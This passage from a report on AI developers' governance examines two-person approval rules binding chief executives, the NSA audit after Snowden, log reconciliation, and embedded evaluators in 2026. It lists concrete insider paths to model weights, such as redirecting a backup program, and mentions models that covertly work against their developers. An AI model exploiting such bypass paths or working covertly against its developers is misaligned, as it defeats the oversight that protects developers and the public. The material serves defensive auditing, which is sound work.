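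One objection to binding chief executives is that directors, usually on behalf of shareholders, give them the legal authority to run the company, and none of those directors or shareholders chose to give a security employee a veto. This objection is strong if nobody can review the veto, but weaker if the chief executive can appeal to the board, because the directors can then overrule the approver in a recorded vote.

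Shared control also makes it unclear who is accountable. If a refusal costs the company a large contract, the directors may ask the chief executive to explain a decision he did not make. An approver could also abuse her power by blocking an operation that would make a model safer. Written reasons and a short deadline for appeals would help with both problems, but they would not prevent the harm from a mistaken refusal made in good faith.

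The objection that a second approval takes too long is weaker for AI developers than for nuclear weapons. If a developer lets one person stop a training run or withdraw a model, the chief executive can also do so alone. Exporting weights and changing training data are less urgent.

The two sides can agree on most operations if they separate the decision from its execution. The chief executive can decide that a partner should receive a model, while an approver checks that the export matches the contract and the board's policies. The approver needs the power to refuse an order that breaks those policies, but not to reject a partnership because she dislikes the company's strategy. Some orders are harder to classify, such as a lawful export that the approver thinks is dangerous. The developer could let her delay such orders until the board has considered them.

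### Why more approvers may not help

Suppose one potential approver in five would obey an improper order, and the chief executive replaces anyone who refuses. If each refusal has a probability q of reaching someone who stops him, his chance of eventually filling one approver's position with a compliant person is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q).

If the rule requires three approvers, he has to succeed with all three, so his chance is one in five cubed, or 1 in 125. The one-in-five figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the approvers decide independently.

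| Refusals that lead someone to stop him | His chance with one approver | His chance with three approvers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 71% | 36% |
| 1 in 2 | 33% | 4% |
| All | 20% | 0.8% |

If nobody stops a chief executive, extra approvers only cause delay. They become valuable once their refusals reach someone with power over the chief executive, which in most companies means the board.

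A founder with voting control holds more than half the shareholder votes, as Mark Zuckerberg has long done at Meta. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, such a founder can usually remove directors. Unless the company's charter forbids it, he can do so in writing, without holding a meeting. A board he can remove this way may be able to delay him by only a few days.

Even a chief executive without voting control may prevail over the board. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to bring him back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Directors deciding whether to back an approver against a popular chief executive would probably remember this dispute, although it was not about an approval rule.

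### Ways to hold an executive to the rule

The simplest measure is to have an approver who reports to the board. The chief executive should have no say in the approver's pay, appointment or dismissal, and the approval system should not accept a replacement until the board confirms it. This works well against a chief executive whom the board can dismiss, but a founder with voting control can replace the directors and then have the new ones replace the approver. The founder would have to do this openly, though, and the delay would give the approver time to warn a regulator.

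An outside key holder is harder to remove. Suppose nobody can decrypt the stored weights without a key share held by an independent organization, as the internet's root key depends on people outside ICANN. The founder's votes then give him no direct power over the holder. He might end the contract, or sue for the share because the company owns the weights, but both take time. The arrangement fails if his own administrators can change the quorum, so the other holders should have to approve any replacement holder. It also protects only stored copies, so he could still order someone to copy the weights from a running server's memory. He could also have the next model encrypted under a key he controls.

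Alerting directors costs little. The system could notify every independent director whenever an executive requests a sensitive operation or someone changes the list of approvers, then wait 24 hours before proceeding. An outside company should send the alerts so that the chief executive cannot have them switched off. Directors will stop reading alerts that arrive daily, so the developer should reserve them for the few operations that need a quorum. Directors may be unable to stop a founder who can remove them, but the founder can no longer act in secret, and they can object in writing or resign.

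A law applies to the company no matter how many votes its founder holds. Delaney and colleagues note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to follow the safety plans they publish, but set no minimum standard for those plans. A developer that included its chief executive in a published two-person rule could therefore make that rule legally binding. An approver could then cite the law when refusing the chief executive, as Twitter's staff could cite the FTC's order. However, enforcement usually comes after the act, and SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not deter a founder who expected to gain billions. Regulators can also be slow or come under political pressure.

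A developer can also make some operations impossible for everyone, including its chief executive. According to Apple's security guide, the keys that let users recover passwords stored in iCloud Keychain are in a group of hardware security modules that allow only a limited number of attempts to enter the correct code. The limit is part of the modules' internal software. Apple says it has destroyed the administrator cards that would allow anyone to change that software, so its chief executive cannot order an employee to use them. If someone tries to alter the software or extract the private key, the modules delete the key.

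Destroying the cards also prevents Apple from making an exception for a good reason or repairing a flaw in that software. An AI developer could accept these limits for extracting a master key or lowering a quorum, but not for exports if it has to send weights to new data centers. Destroying the cards also protects only what is already in the vault. A founder could order a new vault with working administrator cards and put the next model in it, so the developer needs a separate rule for who may build a replacement.

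| Means | Against a chief executive whom the board can dismiss | Against a founder with voting control |
|---|---|---|
| Approver who reports to the board | Strong, if the board supports her | Delays him until he replaces the directors |
| Outside key holder | Strong for stored weights | Strong for stored weights, weak for running or future models |
| Alerts to directors | Lets the board intervene | Creates witnesses, but may not stop him |
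| Law | Gives staff a reason to refuse | The same, though fines may not deter him |
| Making the operation impossible | Strong on the existing system | Strong until he orders a new system |

At a founder-controlled developer, an outside key holder is probably the best way to protect stored weights. Training changes are harder to protect, because an engineer can edit the reward code without an outsider's key. The developer could require an outside organization's signature to start a main training run, but the outsider would need enough expertise to understand what it was signing.

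### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and board oversight.

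The internal controls mainly cover models. Companies agree to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment and to ensure that the models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. None of the four commitments requires a second person for any operation or mentions the chief executive. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

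The board provision is the most relevant to executives. Each company will designate "an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the controls, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee will receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems. If those reports go directly to the committee, directors could learn of an approver's refusal without relying on the chief executive to report it.

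The committee's power depends on who can remove its members. The quoted commitments do not define "independent" or protect members from dismissal, so a founder with voting control could sign the accord and still replace a committee that opposed him. The signatories also agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law could require a company to tell a regulator when it removes a committee member and why. Until then, a committee could use its oversight role to ask to be alerted to executives' requests and to have a say in who replaces an approver.

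## Testing and auditing the controls

A board committee that oversees an approval rule relies on reports that the rule is in force, and those reports can be wrong even if nobody lies. This happened at the US National Security Agency (NSA) after Edward Snowden's disclosures.

### The NSA's two-person rule after Snowden

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the NSA's systems. In June 2013 the agency began 40 security initiatives. One required two people for access to data centers and machine rooms, and others were meant to reduce the number of people with administrator privileges and to monitor those who kept them. The director wanted all 40 finished by June 2015, when the agency told Congress's intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

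The Defense Department's inspector general then checked seven initiatives that covered some of the highest risks. The inspector general's report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), rated two as effective, three as ineffective and two, including the two-person rule, as only partly in place. The report was secret until the department released a redacted version in 2017 after a Freedom of Information Act request, according to Government Executive (2017).

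The auditors visited four sites, where they read policies and logs, interviewed managers and tried to open the server racks. Staff followed a consistent process for authorizing entry to the rooms. But inside, the auditors found unlocked racks at three sites and too little oversight of people and equipment. The agency also had no guidance on managing keys, presumably those to the racks. Someone authorized to enter could therefore have reached a server she had no reason to touch, unless her companion was watching closely.

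The agency also could not show how many privileged users it had before the leak, because it had kept the list in a spreadsheet that it no longer had. It withdrew privileged access from some users, made them reapply, and recorded the reduction as complete in July 2013, but the number of privileged users then rose steadily.

The NSA answered that it had acted urgently after a serious breach, that its layered defenses had significantly reduced the risk, and that no plan could remove the risk entirely. These points are reasonable, but the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General objected more narrowly that the agency never decided beforehand how it would measure completion. In some cases, staff declared an initiative complete before writing the internal report on it. A developer can avoid this by writing down, before it introduces a rule, which test results would show that the rule is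 not working.

The audit covered four sites that the auditors did not choose at random, and redactions hide many details. It doesn't show whether the two-person rule ever stopped anyone. But it is good evidence that even an organization with strong reasons to guard against insider threats can report a control as finished when it isn't.

### Listing every single-person path

Assessors should start from the weights, the training pipeline and the production service rather than from the approval tool. They are looking for ways to bypass the tool, and its records cover only people who used it.

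For model weights, auditors list every place that holds a copy, every account or program that can read each copy, and everyone who can control that account or program. They then repeat the last step for those people's accounts, which adds people such as the administrators who can reset their passwords.

Many paths combine permissions that look harmless separately. Suppose an engineer cannot read the weights but can edit the settings of the program that backs them up. The program has permission to read the weights, so she can change the backup location to a storage folder she controls and wait for the next backup. An assessor who reviewed her permissions one at a time would probably approve all of them.

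| Where to look | How one person might act alone | What testers can try |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud root account, which controls everything the developer rents from a provider | One person has both the password and the login device | Sign in with what one person holds, or through account recovery |
| Backups | Someone restores a copy outside the protected environment | Restore a dummy file there |
| Build machines | An administrator alters a program after its review | Alter a harmless program and see whether it runs in production |
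| Vendors | A support technician opens a session on a live system | Report a fault and see what the technician can reach |
| Old accounts | Someone uses a departed approver's account as well as their own | Submit a request from one and approve it from the other |
| Approval system | An administrator adds an approver or lowers the quorum | Attempt both changes from one account |

No list is certain to be complete, but two teams working separately can estimate what is missing. Suppose one team finds 20 paths and the other finds 15, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20 paths, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all the paths, there are

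15 / 0.6 = 25

in total. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23, which suggests that about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because a path that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

### Having testers attempt each path

The testers need written authorization that specifies which systems they may touch and when they must stop. To test a vendor's systems, they also need the vendor's permission. Their target should be a dummy checkpoint, a file of random numbers with the same size and protections as a real model, so that they can attempt a complete theft without risking real weights.

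Testers should start with an ordinary engineer's access and repeat the test with an administrator's. Delaney and colleagues also recommend scenarios in which a state intelligence service helps an insider. The staff who monitor the systems should not know about the test in advance, because it also measures their response. If the system blocks an attempt but nobody notices, a real insider could keep trying other paths.

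In 2025 Anthropic reported that outside specialists simulated attacks on its systems, and that earlier third-party audits had led to important suggestions for the design of its controls. It gave no test results for its two-party rule. A developer can repeat the tests after every major change to its systems, because a change may reopen a way around the controls. For example, an engineer who moves the backups to a new provider may undo a colleague's earlier fix.

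### Asking approvers what they checked

Planted requests show whether approvers catch flaws that the testing team thought of. To learn how approvers handle ordinary work, auditors can choose real approvals at random and, within a few days, ask each approver what she looked at and what would have made her refuse. They then compare her answers with the system's record of the documents she opened. If she says she approved an export because the same colleague sends one every month, she has revealed a weakness, and her manager should not punish her for saying so.

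As with planted requests, a perfect result does not rule out careless approvals. If one approval in 20 were careless, a random sample of 60 would still include none of them about 5 percent of the time.

### Reconciling 1,000 reads of the weights

The assessors then compare the log of operations with the log of approvals. Suppose a developer's storage system recorded 1,000 reads of raw weights last year, apart from the routine loading by servers that answer users. Of these, 960 match an approval and 25 came from documented services, such as a program that checks stored files for damage. That leaves

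1,000 − 960 − 25 = 15

unexplained reads.

When assessors compare the log of reads with the log of approvals, the log of reads must come from the storage system. If it came from the approval tool, a read that bypassed the tool would appear in neither log, and the comparison would miss it. A read should match an approval only if the person and file are the same and the time falls within the approved period, and each approval should count only for the reads it allowed. If the assessors matched only names and dates, an engineer with permission to read one checkpoint could read five others the same day, and all of the reads would appear to be approved.

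The developer should handle each of the 15 reads as a possible theft until someone other than the person who made the read can explain it. The reads are not evidence of 15 thefts, but a 1.5 percent error rate is not acceptable here because a thief may need only one read. An approval that a colleague writes afterwards does not count as an explanation. Investigators need to know which file the person or program opened, how much data it read and where the data went.

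Suppose auditors find that nine reads failed to match because a server's clock was an hour slow, four came from an undocumented backup program, and two came from an engineer who used a debugging tool during an outage. The first nine are faults in the records. For the next four, the developer must find out who can control the backup program. The last two matter most, even if the engineer was honest, because they show that one person can read the weights alone. The developer should close that path and search older logs for anyone else who used it.

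If investigators can't explain a read, perhaps because the relevant logs have expired, they should report it as unexplained. Calling it "presumed harmless" would hide that the developer doesn't know whether it was harmless.

The other 985 reads need some attention too, because an approval can be a formality and someone who controls a documented service can misuse it. Assessors should also look for approvals with no matching read. The requester may have changed her mind, or the read may have happened and the storage system failed to record it. Assessors can test for missing records by making 20 authorized reads by different routes and checking that all 20 appear.

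### Figures that can improve while the control gets worse

Directors can't read the logs themselves, so they need a few regular figures.

| Figure | How it can mislead | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions open | The count falls if staff turn exceptions into permanent permissions, and one exception for a root account matters more than 50 for test servers | The age of the oldest, and how many could expose weights or training |
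| Time to approve | Approvals get faster when approvers stop reading | The shares approved in under a minute and after more than a day |
| Refusals | A low number can mean good requests, lenient approvers, or requesters who withdraw before a refusal | Withdrawals, and results from planted requests |
| Emergency uses | Zero can mean that staff have an easier way around the rule | The number of urgent requests, and the result of the last drill |

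Average approval time can hide both rushed reviews and long delays. If approvers accept nine requests after 30 seconds each and a tenth after five hours, the average is about 30 minutes, which looks like careful work even though nine requests got almost no review and the tenth requester waited most of a working day.

The developer should also report how many reads are unexplained and how many single-person paths are still open. Managers whose bonuses depend on these numbers will be tempted to stop looking for more such reads and paths, so the people counting them should not report to the managers who run the controls.

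### What other industries learned about self-assessment

A developer's staff can do all of this work themselves, but outsiders then have to trust the developer's account of the results. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in fields that include nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards. They concluded that self-assessment alone does not ensure compliance.

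US health regulators at first relied mainly on health care organizations to assess their own compliance with the privacy law HIPAA. When the regulators began auditing a sample, they found that many organizations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department let contractors certify their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found failings such as missing multi-factor authentication. The department now requires many contractors to have an independent assessment.

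Outside audits can also suffer from too few staff or poor tools. HIPAA covers more than a million organizations, and its enforcement office was at one point down to 60 investigators. In the payment-card industry, some approved scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. Few organizations build the most capable AI models, so an AI regulator would probably have more trouble finding people able to do the audits than keeping up with the number of them.

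Mitch and colleagues set out several options for AI. Under the strictest, a government body would inspect high-risk developers and run its own penetration tests. They expect this option to provide the most security and cost companies the most. An industry-run certification program would be cheaper but might set weaker standards to attract members. The researchers had little public data on how secure the regulated organizations were, so their comparison is better evidence about compliance than about security.

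The proposal by Delaney and colleagues relies on reports to regulators at least every three months. Companies would explain any evidence they left out and present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions. This would make a vague claim about multi-party authorization harder to defend, but a regulator who only reads reports would have the same problem as the NSA. Delaney and colleagues accept that the value of reporting depends on whether regulators can assess the reports.

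### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. On September 18 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. In October it gave similar access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction.

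OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said their work also supported its commitments under the White House accord.

Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which said that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture appears to fail that condition, since it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluation (AFP, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*), though it says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

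METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the objection to the whole field, where the same people and funders recur. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. If METR and Transluce agreed about OpenAI, that would be somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organizations. These ties matter less for log reconciliation, because a second firm can repeat the count if the developer gives both firms the complete logs.

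The evaluators' access may be a bigger problem. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's terms require its staff to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

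Both limits would seriously weaken an audit of approvals. If the developer chooses which approvers an auditor may interview, the sample is no longer random. And a message asking a colleague to "just approve this one" is more likely to be in Slack than in the approval log.

It is also unclear whether anyone will audit the approvals. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the four assignments at OpenAI as covering how models behave and whether safeguards and monitoring would detect misbehavior. None tests whether one employee could export the weights. METR's findings at Anthropic can cover the company's practices, so METR could examine approvals there if it had time.

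The evaluators have little time, though. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He is probably right about the whole company, but checking one control is a much smaller job. Sixty half-hour interviews with approvers take 30 hours, and a program can do most of the log matching. Searching for ways one person could carry out a sensitive operation alone would take far longer, and the evaluators would need help from people who know the systems.

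### What to publish

Public information about controls lets customers, researchers and legislators judge a developer's claims, but it can also help a thief. Delaney and colleagues would put the details of insider protections in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious employee could use those details as a guide. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for letting evaluators see sensitive information and publish their conclusions.

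Some details of an authorization rule are riskier to publish than others. An attacker gains little from learning that exports need approval from three of five people, but a great deal from learning their names, as the Brink's-Mat robbers did. Alarm thresholds and any remaining ways for one person to act alone are just as sensitive. A developer can safely publish which operations its rule covers, whether the rule binds executives, who last tested it and what the testers were not allowed to examine. It should give the names, thresholds and remaining gaps only to the auditor or regulator.

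Whether to publish the number of open paths is a harder decision. Publishing it puts pressure on the developer to close them, but an attacker could also learn from it that looking for one is worthwhile. A capable attacker would assume this anyway, and the developer can reduce the risk by publishing the number a few months late and describing each path only after closing it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. The proposal concerns models that covertly work against their developers, but the method also suits approval rules well. A developer could claim publicly that no single person, including its chief executive, can export the weights of a named model. An outside team would then try to export them and publish whether it succeeded, keeping any technique that worked confidential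 until the developer had fixed the flaw.
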